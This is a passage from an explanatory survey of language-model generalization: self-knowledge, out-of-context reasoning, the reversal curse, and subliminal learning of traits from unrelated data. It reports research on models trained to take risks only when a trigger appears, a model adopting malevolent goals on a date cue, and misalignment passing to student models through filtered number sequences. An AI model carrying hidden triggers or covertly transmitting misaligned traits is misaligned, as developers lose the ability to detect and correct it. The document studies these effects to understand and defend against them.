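Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation that makes the result less surprising. They found that training Gemma 3 12B on safe or risky choices amounted to adding a nearly fixed vector to the model's internal activity, even when it was reading unrelated text, such as a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The words closest to the vector for safe choices included "cautious" and "lowering". This vector makes the model more likely to choose cautiously, and it should also make the model more likely to call itself "cautious". The self-description may therefore be a by-product of a general shift towards a concept the model already had.

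*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the same findings as evidence of introspection. It also describes an experiment that is harder to explain by a shift towards one concept. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different attributes of the options. The model could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of its own choices.

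If models have real self-knowledge, they should predict their own behaviour better than they predict the behaviour of AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine behavioural evaluations. Models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.04, or at 0.24 when they saw the exact test items. When the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

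These results are compatible with the risk experiments, because Blandfort and Pawar mostly measured ordinary behaviour rather than a habit that training had just strengthened. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after training had made them misaligned than after further training had realigned them. Asking a model about itself may therefore reveal a large recent change, but it is a poor way to predict the model's behaviour in general.

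### Unseen presidents

Betley and colleagues ran an experiment whose result nobody could have predicted reliably from the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer as a particular US president when the prompt contained a certain string of digits. Two digits in a fixed position gave the president's number, so "57201609" stood for the 16th president, Abraham Lincoln. They left some presidents out of the training data and tested whether the model would act as those presidents when the prompt contained their numbers.

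It succeeded with some random seeds and failed with others. In the successful runs, accuracy on the unseen presidents rose rapidly from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no corresponding change in the training loss.

Someone who read every training row could find the rule and say which president a new string should trigger, but couldn't predict whether a particular run would learn it. Even a predictor who knows that half of all seeds succeed has an expected surprisal of 1 bit per run, or 0.72 bits if a fifth succeed. No better forecast can remove this entropy. Watching the training loss wouldn't reveal when a run had learned the rule. Knowing the seed would help only someone who then ran the training, because there is no known way to work out the result from the seed alone.

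The average accuracy would also be a misleading forecast. If half the runs reach 100% and the rest stay near zero, a forecast of 50% is wrong for every run. A team that tried only one seed could have reported that GPT-4.1 generalizes perfectly here or that it can't generalize at all, depending on the seed.

### Three predictors compared

For the other cases, we can compare a person who sees one training row, a person who sees them all, and the same model with the rows in its prompt. Suppose each person gives a probability of 0.1 to the model being able to state a conclusion of this kind, in line with the doubts of the researchers Evans asked. Let c be the probability they give to the particular conclusion, assuming the model can state one. The surprisal is then

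S = log₂(1/0.1) + log₂(1/c) = 3.3 + log₂(1/c).

A person who sees all the rows can work out the conclusion, so c is close to 1. For a person who sees one row, c depends on the case. If a biased coin favours one side 80% of the time, a single flip that lands heads gives c = 0.8. The other values are rough assumptions:

- **City:** ten plausible cities lie on the ring around Sydney, so c = 0.1.
- **Function:** four simple functions turn 19 into 6, so c = 0.25.
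- **Risk:** one gamble is as likely as not to reflect a taste for risk, so c = 0.5.
- **Hitler:** a liking for Wagner points to Hitler with c = 0.001.

We need a different rule for the model with the rows in its prompt. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.9 that training produces the conclusion if prompting does, and 0.1 if prompting doesn't. The table shows the resulting surprisals in bits.

| Trained model's behaviour | Person, one row | Person, all rows | Same model, rows in prompt |
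|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German as Pangolin | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Names Paris | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Says the coin favours heads | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Defines the function | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Calls itself risk-seeking | 4.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Identifies as Hitler | 13.3 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The risk score in the last column assumes that a model would recognise the pattern in its prompt, and the Hitler score relies on the Llama result. The German score is for training with paraphrases. Without them, the prompting rule would still have given success a probability of 0.9, and the failure would have scored 3.3 bits.

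The less each row reveals on its own, the more it helps to read all of them, as with the facts about Hitler. But reading them doesn't help a person judge whether the model can combine them. Someone who has seen these results and raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.8 would score only 0.3 bits in the second column.

Even a person who reads all the training rows may miss the conclusion a model draws from them. Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that match the good Terminator of the later films. When told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator. No training row contained the date or a malevolent goal, so to predict this, a reader would have needed to recognise the character and remember the first film.

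### Progress since 2023 and remaining limits

In a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans described two ways a model could reach such conclusions. It could retrieve the facts one after another while answering, or combine them during training and later retrieve only the result. Evans thought the first was very unlikely to work for a chain of 100 facts, and said out-of-context reasoning seemed to improve less with model size than expected.

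Models have since become much better at combining facts they already know. Ryan Greenblatt reported in 2025 that recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out any reasoning. Evans calls this a notable update on earlier work, and in the interview with 80,000 Hours described progress in this ability as rapid. A forecast based on the 9% score from 2023 would probably be far too low for today's models.

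Progress is less clear for conclusions that depend on many training rows. The outcome can depend on details of the training that aren't visible in the data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of Gemma 3 12B on the city or function data, it showed almost no ability to state the conclusions. Training a single well-chosen layer worked much better, probably because the model overfitted less. They also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models learned to do this almost perfectly, but were worse than the untrained model at reporting that they had a trigger. The shift to a 19th-century persona after training on old bird names appears in some models but not others, and Evans says the reason is still unclear.

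Most of these experiments also make the task easier than in ordinary training. The datasets contain little irrelevant material, and a code such as "City 50337" shows the model that there is something to identify. When Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on a mixture of two unnamed functions, it beat the baseline at identifying them but still did poorly. They concluded in 2024 that models were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety, such as reconstructing dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from the training data. That judgement is now old, but later fine-tuning experiments don't settle the question, because they also use small datasets built for the purpose. In pretraining, the relevant facts would be scattered among a vast number of unrelated documents.

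## Facts that models learn in one direction only

Unlike the successes in the previous section, the reversal curse is surprising because models fail to draw an expected conclusion. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked about B, although the answer follows so directly that most people would hardly call it an inference.

"A is B" is only shorthand, since swapping the two sides isn't always valid: every dog is a mammal, but not every mammal is a dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test using a fact and its proper inverse, such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice". Otherwise, a model may score well by reversing statements whose reversal is invalid.

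### The 2023 experiments

Two members of the group behind the Pangolin chatbot experiments noticed the effect during that work. To test it on facts that no model could already have learned, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another set of 30 the description did. A third set gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 documents in total.

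After fine-tuning, the largest GPT-3 model answered new questions with these accuracies:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an effect of the scoring, because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name.

Berglund and colleagues also compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to the correct name and to a random one, given the description. They tested four model sizes with three seeds each. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference, and in 11 the correct name was on average slightly less likely. Some of the random names may have come from the facts with the description first, which had trained the model to produce those names.

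More data didn't help. With 40,000 documents, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Llama models showed the same pattern when trained on instructions. They answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions had the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", but less than 7% when the form was "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

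In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which order the names appeared in in GPT-4's training data. The test also used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, which made a gap more likely. Privacy training may also have led GPT-4 to avoid some questions about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed a similar asymmetry, so privacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

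### Why learning one direction leaves the other unchanged

Take the training sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of A Journey Through Time". Write A for her name, r for "is the director of" and B for the film's title. Next-token training adjusts the weights to reduce

−log P(A) − log P(r | A) − log P(B | A, r).

In each term, the model predicts some text from the text before it. The reverse question depends on the probability of A after "The director of A Journey Through Time is", which appears in none of the terms. Probability theory doesn't require that probability to rise either, because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and the two sentences are different strings even though they state the same fact. One can be likely and the other unlikely without contradiction.

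The simplest model that learns this way is a table with a separate score for every answer after every context. In one training step with learning rate η, the score of answer y after the training context x changes by

- η × (1 − P(y | x)) if y is the correct answer
- −η × P(y | x) otherwise.

The scores for all other contexts stay the same. Suppose the table covers 1,000 directors and 1,000 films, all equally likely at the start. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington might raise the probability of her film, given her name, from 0.001 to 0.9. The probability of her name, given the film, is still 0.001, the same as any other director's. This matches the experiment, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

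A real language model uses the same weights for many contexts, so training on one sentence could also change the answer to the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about the film to the model's internal representation of Daphne Barrington. Adding her name to the representation of the film would also make sense, but they call the update "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model predicts the film from her name, not on any later need to predict her name from the film.

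In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a single-layer transformer trained only on forward facts ends up giving every candidate name the same score on the reverse question. (The transformer is the network design behind most language models.) The proof makes strong simplifications, such as fixing how much attention the model gives each word. It explains how the failure can arise, but doesn't establish that larger models fail for the same reason.

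Other evidence suggests that the effect also occurs in pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual pretraining documents affected a model's answers. Documents that gave the two names in the same order as the question and answer had far more influence than documents that gave them in the opposite order.

### Who should have been surprised

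Suppose three people had forecast whether the correct name would be no more likely than a random one after training. The first and third probabilities below are invented. The second follows the previous section's rule that if prompting produces a conclusion, training will also produce it with probability 0.9.

| Basis of the forecast | Probability of the failure | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
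| Identity is symmetric | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| The same model reverses facts in its prompt | 0.10 | 3.3 |
| The training objective doesn't reward the reverse | 0.80 | 0.3 |

The first forecaster assumes that a model that has learned a fact also knows its obvious consequences. That is reasonable to assume about people, but it would also mislead someone who thinks of a language model as simulating a knowledgeable person. A comment on Berglund, Tong and colleagues' forum post, *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, points out that, on this view, a model that has the fact and is simulating someone who could easily answer the reversed question should answer it correctly.

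The second forecaster has direct evidence about the model. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. The models can therefore reverse facts, but they don't do this with facts stored in their weights.

The third forecaster was right, and some people said they had reasoned this way. A commenter on the forum post called the result "pretty unsurprising", because looking up B from A and looking up A from B are different mechanisms. In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* (2023), a blogger also reports not being very surprised. Both wrote after the result was public, so hindsight may have affected their judgement. But the reasoning was available earlier. In 2021 researchers had described parts of a transformer as a store of one-way associations, and others had found that editing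 a fact in one direction didn't change the reverse.

There was also a good argument against the third forecaster. Writers often vary the order of a sentence, so a text containing "A is B" makes "B is A" more likely to occur elsewhere. A model that had fully learned this pattern would raise the probability of the reversed sentence because doing so improves its predictions, which requires no logical inference. Berglund and colleagues therefore describe the result as a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the model hasn't learned how facts generally appear in text.

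A forecaster who always predicted failure when the objective didn't directly reward a conclusion would also have been wrong about the hidden cities. No training row required GPT-3.5 to say that City 50337 was Paris. If the forecaster had given that success a probability of 0.2, its surprise would have been 2.3 bits. A better rule would base the forecast on whether a conclusion helps the model predict its training data. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps with thousands of distances, whereas linking the film back to Daphne Barrington helps with none of the sentences about her. This rule fits both results, but it was easier to think of after seeing them.

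### The same facts in a prompt and in training

In the 2023 prompt test, each prompt contained the relevant fact, while the fine-tuned model had to learn many facts at once. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then asked the same questions in both cases. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the data.

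In a test using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the model had to give the correct name a higher probability than three others. It was almost always right with the dataset in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model gave the highest probability to names it had been trained to produce. Its near-zero score therefore reflects a bias towards those names as well as a failure to connect the description to the correct name. If all four names had appeared only at the start of training sentences, the model would presumably have scored near 25%.

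The advantage of prompting was smaller on comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar words interfere with the model's use of a long prompt.

They also found an exception to the reversal curse. They wrote short encyclopedia-style articles about a hierarchy of 110 categories, modelled on real animals and objects but with invented words. After ordinary fine-tuning on these articles, the model reversed relations more often than chance, though prompting still worked better. The connected facts may have provided another route to the answer. For example, a model trained on the equivalent of "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could associate eagles with birds through the wings. An isolated fact about an invented director offers no such route, so a model's knowledge of a well-described subject may be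 less one-sided than the 2023 experiments suggest.

These experiments used one model, which is now old. But the basic contrast between prompting and fine-tuning had already appeared in several others.

### Negated statements

Hunter and colleagues pair the reversal curse with a second failure to form true beliefs that the training data support. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) describes this second failure, in which models fail to learn negations in training. A person who reads that a claim is false would normally stop believing it, so this failure should also surprise anyone who expects a model to learn what its training text means.

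The training objective suggests one possible cause. Training on the sentence "Daphne Barrington did not direct A Journey Through Time" still makes the film's title more likely after her name. A model can learn to predict every word of the sentence, including "not", without becoming more likely to answer "no" when asked whether she directed the film. Someone who reasons from the objective would be less surprised here too. But the training text states the correct belief outright, which it doesn't do for a reversed fact.

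### Rewritten and reversed training text

The most direct remedy is to add the missing direction to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to do this. It rephrased and reversed individual sentences, and drew inferences from each document with the rest of the dataset in its prompt. Fine-tuning on both the original and added text raised accuracy on the invented celebrities to about the level of prompting. On the category hierarchy, it often did better than prompting. The method requires extra computation before training, but the fine-tuned model can then answer without the dataset in its prompt.

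In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact in the backwards version. A backwards version of the example would begin with "A Journey Through Time" and end with "Daphne Barrington". This gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation, and better results on standard tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of original text.

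Another approach hides words and trains the model to recover them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this by training models on some facts in one direction only and others in both. On the invented celebrities, BERT, an older model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, reached 86.4% in the reverse direction. Gemma 3 4B processes text only from left to right, so they gave it each passage with words hidden, followed by the full passage, and it reached 45.0%. When they never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% for both models. The improvement therefore depended on training the model to produce that name.

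In a comment on Berglund and colleagues' forum post, one reader objects that training on reversed text sidesteps the interesting question of whether a model can get "B is A" from "A is B", because reversed text supplies "B is A" directly. Coda-Forno and colleagues' analysis of the models' internal activity supports this objection. The representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. A simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The test could detect only linear relationships, so a more complicated link remains possible.

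Ma and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages, never putting the husband's name before the wife's. They added statements that seem to contain no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". The model then answered about half the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none after ordinary training.

This success depended heavily on the training data and settings. When Ma and colleagues replaced the statement about Alice's husband with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It also varied between 12% and 55% with the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Sometimes the model learned to copy the name in the question and answered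 that Bob's wife was Bob. Even so, the experiment shows that a model trained left to right can learn to reverse, though a forecaster reasoning from the training objective might easily assume it can't.

Changing the architecture may not completely remove the problem. Diffusion language models fill in gaps in any order, so they can learn to predict a name from the text after it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that these models weaken the asymmetry but that recent analyses still find reversal failures.

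### How recent models do

Current chatbots rarely fail as completely as the models in the 2023 experiments. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer to the direct question is whichever name comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the answer to the reverse question is the earlier one. They counted only facts that a model could complete when given the original passage, so that a wrong answer wouldn't simply mean the model had never learned the fact.

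Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse, so errors were about one and a half times as common in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models showed this kind of gap. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, its gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are no longer the best available, so the gap may have changed since.

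These figures don't show that newer models have learned to reverse facts. Wikipedia may mention Oasis before the Boardwalk, but other pages in the training data may mention them in the reverse order. GPT-5 may be able to answer many reverse questions because it trained on both orders. To find out whether the limitation remains, researchers would have to train a recent model on new facts in one order only, as Berglund and colleagues did.

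Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, and that models do have the two-way association. Their main evidence is that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list of answers. But a model could also choose correctly using only the direction it has learned. If "Oasis" is among the options, it can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk and then pick Oasis. Lampinen and colleagues also compared four names, but without showing them to the model, and the fine-tuned model failed.

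Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model name candidate answers and check each one in the learned direction. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) gives two other reasons why reasoning helps with simple facts. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts may make the right one easier to retrieve.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect matters. In the forum discussion, a co-author of the 2023 paper said that it probably didn't matter much in practice, since many facts appear in both orders and nobody had noticed the problem before. Golovneva and colleagues reply that it persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because a large share of facts are rare. A rare fact may appear in only one order, and the same is likely true of facts in a small set of new documents that a developer uses to fine-tune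 a model.

The blogger who was not very surprised sees the effect as a limit on looking up knowledge, not on reasoning. The success of prompting supports this view. People have a similar limit, since they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as stark as their experiment, in which learning a fact in one direction did not detectably help models recall it in the other.

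## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model learns something that its training data don't seem to mention, whereas the reversal curse is a failure to learn something that the data plainly imply. Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues, who named the effect in 2025, had a language model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on these numbers, developed the same preference.

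### The 2025 experiments

Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student, as in distillation, the common practice of training one model to imitate another's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the design in four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of cats, with a system prompt or by fine-tuning.
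2. This teacher answers prompts that have nothing to do with the trait, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these prompts and answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

The student usually starts as a copy of the original model, without the trait, and it never sees the teacher's system prompt. Researchers also filter the answers before training. In a replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) discarded every answer that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples.

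Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025) reproduces the abstract of the original paper, which reports the same effect when the teacher is misaligned, and when it writes code or step-by-step reasoning. The post calls the name "subliminal learning" somewhat misleading. In psychology, people could interpret a subliminal stimulus normally if it were above the threshold of awareness, but a person could study these numbers indefinitely and find no reference to owls.

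Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the number experiment on the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using system prompts to give the teachers their traits. The table shows the percentage of answers with the trait before and after training. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Teacher's trait | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
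|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | 1.1 | 30.7 ± 15.7 | 1.0 | 17.8 ± 22.5 |
| Prefers cats | 1.7 | 6.5 ± 5.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Prefers dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 ± 21.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Prefers tigers | 7.9 | 16.1 ± 25.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 ± 1.0 |
| Prefers whales | 0.6 | 48.1 ± 29.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.2 |
| Misaligned | 0.0 | 29.5 ± 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 ± 0.6 |

Results vary widely between runs for some animals. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the numbers matters much more than the seed used in training.

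Cloud and colleagues did not observe traits passing from teacher to student when the two had different base models. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma, choosing the sequences that looked most promising for each student. Qwen gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time after training on numbers from a misaligned Qwen, but 0.4% and 0.0% after training on numbers from a misaligned Llama and a misaligned Gemma. For owls, the rates with the same three teacher models were 10.4%, 1.0% and 2.1%.

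This comparison counts against two simple explanations. If the numbers had an ordinary meaning, as 666 does, a different model should have picked it up. If training on numbers merely weakened Qwen's safety training, Llama's numbers should have done so too. However, Liu and colleagues cite a case in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions. Such records contain much more information than lists of numbers and may include ordinary clues.

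### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. If a student starts with the same weights its teacher started with and takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, the step doesn't move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's own objective. For example, if the teacher was trained to prefer owls, imitating its numbers can't at first weaken the student's preference for owls.

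Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the argument to first order, which means ignoring terms that become negligible for small steps. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the error that the teacher's training reduces. The teacher takes one small step of size ε:

Δ = −ε∇L(θ₀).

Let J be the matrix that describes how each output on the chosen inputs responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size α to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

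δ ≈ αJᵀJΔ.

The resulting change in the teacher's error is

∇L(θ₀) · δ ≈ −(α/ε)‖JΔ‖² ≤ 0.

To first order, the error can't rise, because a squared length can't be negative. The choice of inputs affects J, and so the size of the change, but not its sign. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix K, and KᵀJ replaces JᵀJ. The change can then have either sign, so the error can rise.

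The argument relies on three assumptions:

- The teacher and student start with identical weights.
- The teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on its own objective.
- The student takes a small step of ordinary gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs.

The experiments with language models don't fully meet the theorem's last two assumptions. A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the prompted teachers. The student also takes many training steps, and it trains on sampled numbers, which are a noisy version of the teacher's probabilities.

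The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be zero. It also applies to the teacher's objective as a whole, not to every behaviour the teacher learned. Suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's step is Δ = (1, −0.05), and the student is trained on a single output whose gradient with respect to the weights is J = (0.1, 1). Then JΔ is 0.05, and with α = 1 the student moves by (0.005, 0.05). This improves the teacher's objective slightly, but the second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, so a behaviour that depended only on that weight would change the wrong way.

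### After the first step

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on labelled digits using the ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and trains on images of random noise to match only the teacher's extra outputs. The student still learns to read digits.

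*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this with 100 seeds. The students averaged 55% accuracy, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%, while guessing would give 10%. At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would improve its digit reading. The two were positively aligned on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed this shared component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A very weak alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists over many steps.

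The transfer doesn't always persist. Zhang and Chen found that the student's accuracy first rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the starting weights. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to match the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits alone. In a narrow, simple network, the student's confusion rate was about 41% of the teacher's. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, students picked up almost none of the confusion, even though they shared their teachers' starting weights.

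Random noise works better as input than real images in the digit experiment. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, attribute this to noise activating all of the network's internal features, while images of one kind activate only some of them.

### Three predictors compared

Suppose we ask three forecasters before the owl experiment whether the student will name owls clearly more often and, if so, whether the rate will pass 20%. The probabilities below are invented.

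| Basis of the forecast | Clear rise | Above 20%, given a rise | Surprisal of both (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | 0.02 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| The same model with the numbers in its prompt | 0.02 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| The theorem | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.5 |

The first two forecasts reflect tests by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that the team asked other language models to judge the data and also tried in-context learning, but neither method could identify the trait. The earlier figure of 0.1 for conclusions that prompting misses would be too high here, because no list of numbers implies a love of owls. A classifier could probably learn to separate an owl-loving teacher's numbers from neutral ones if it had labelled examples of both, but whoever labelled them would already know about the owls.

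For the third forecaster, the direction contributes only 0.2 bits and the size contributes 3.3. This forecaster also has information that isn't in the data, which is the teacher's preference for owls and the starting weights it shares with the student. The theorem doesn't help without that information. The probability of 0.90 is also somewhat optimistic, because the theorem would still hold if the owl rate hadn't changed.

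Nobody appears to have made the third forecast in advance. Cloud and colleagues published the theorem with the experiments, to help explain them. But an expert could have worked out the direction earlier, because the mathematics is elementary and researchers had known since 2015 that a teacher's output probabilities can pass on information that its answers don't show.

### How numbers can carry a preference

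Liu and colleagues measure how strongly each answer r to a prompt p reflects the trait:

G = log P(r | trait prompt, p) − log P(r | neutral prompt, p).

G is the difference in surprisal between two predictors, here the same model with two system prompts. The average of G over answers the teacher wrote under the trait prompt is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive unless the trait prompt has no effect on the numbers.

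Even a tiny effect adds up over many numbers. Suppose a love of owls raises the probability of one number from 1.0% to 1.2% and lowers all the others in proportion. The average of G is 0.00027 bits per number, but 100,000 numbers provide about 27 bits of evidence, enough to multiply the odds of the trait by more than 100 million. A person who counted would find the number about 1,200 times instead of 1,000 but would have no reason to connect it with owls, while a student with the teacher's weights already has that connection.

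Examples with a positive G tend to push the student towards the state that the trait prompt would have put it in, which Liu and colleagues call trait-direction drift. Across their settings, the correlation between a single example's G and the movement it caused at the start of training was only 0.05 to 0.27. But when they sorted the data by G and trained ten students on different portions, the correlation between a portion's average G and the student's movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Penalizing movement in this direction during training cut Qwen's misaligned answers from 29.5% to 6.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. A developer can use this defence only against traits known in advance.

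In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe the direction as a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's internal activity. They measured the average shift that a trait prompt causes in the teacher. Removing this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and adding it without a trait prompt produced transfer. The theorem's reasoning can therefore apply approximately to a prompted teacher, with the vector in place of the change in weights.

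The steering account also suggests why transfer fails between base models. The vector makes a model talk about owls and also shifts the numbers it generates in ways peculiar to that model. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it favor owls. In a different model, the owl vector would shift the numbers differently, so learning it wouldn't help the student reproduce the teacher's numbers.

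Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this. Their students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had created the teacher with one, not with a system prompt. Some of the disagreement may arise because they compared the students with a vector for the animal in general, while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the prompt itself. Both teams agree that the link between owls and numbers is largely an accident of the particular model. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared, transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Noise should have weakened the link if it were based on meaning, for example if a model fond of cats produced more nines because cats are said to have nine lives.

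The noise in sampled numbers explains why the effect needs so much data. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, gave a teacher a known steering vector and trained only a matching vector in the student. The student recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences when trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities, but fell well short even with tens of thousands when trained on only the sampled numbers.

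Their analysis also extends the theorem's picture to many steps. The vector has many components, and some have much more influence on the numbers than others. If λ measures a component's influence and η is the learning rate, then after k steps without sampling noise the student has recovered a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of that component. With ηλ = 0.01, this is 63% after 100 steps, but with ηλ = 0.0001 it is only 1%. The first steps therefore point in a distorted direction, and long training corrects the distortion. But long training on sampled numbers also amplifies their noise in the slow components, and only fresh samples can reduce it.

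The student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training often strengthens related traits as well, so a teacher that prefers emerald might lead its student to prefer a similar colour. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the teachers always like the animal being tested, so the results can't show whether the student learns to like the animal or just to mention it more. Using a teacher that hates owls would help to distinguish the two.

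### Varying the teacher and the data separately

In ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, the teacher both writes the text and supplies the behaviour to imitate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) separated these roles by having one model write the answers and another supply the probabilities for each next token. One of the teachers was misaligned on medical tutoring and another on summaries about sport.

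| Model supplying the probabilities | Model writing the answers | Student's misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 52.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 12.8% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 16.4% |

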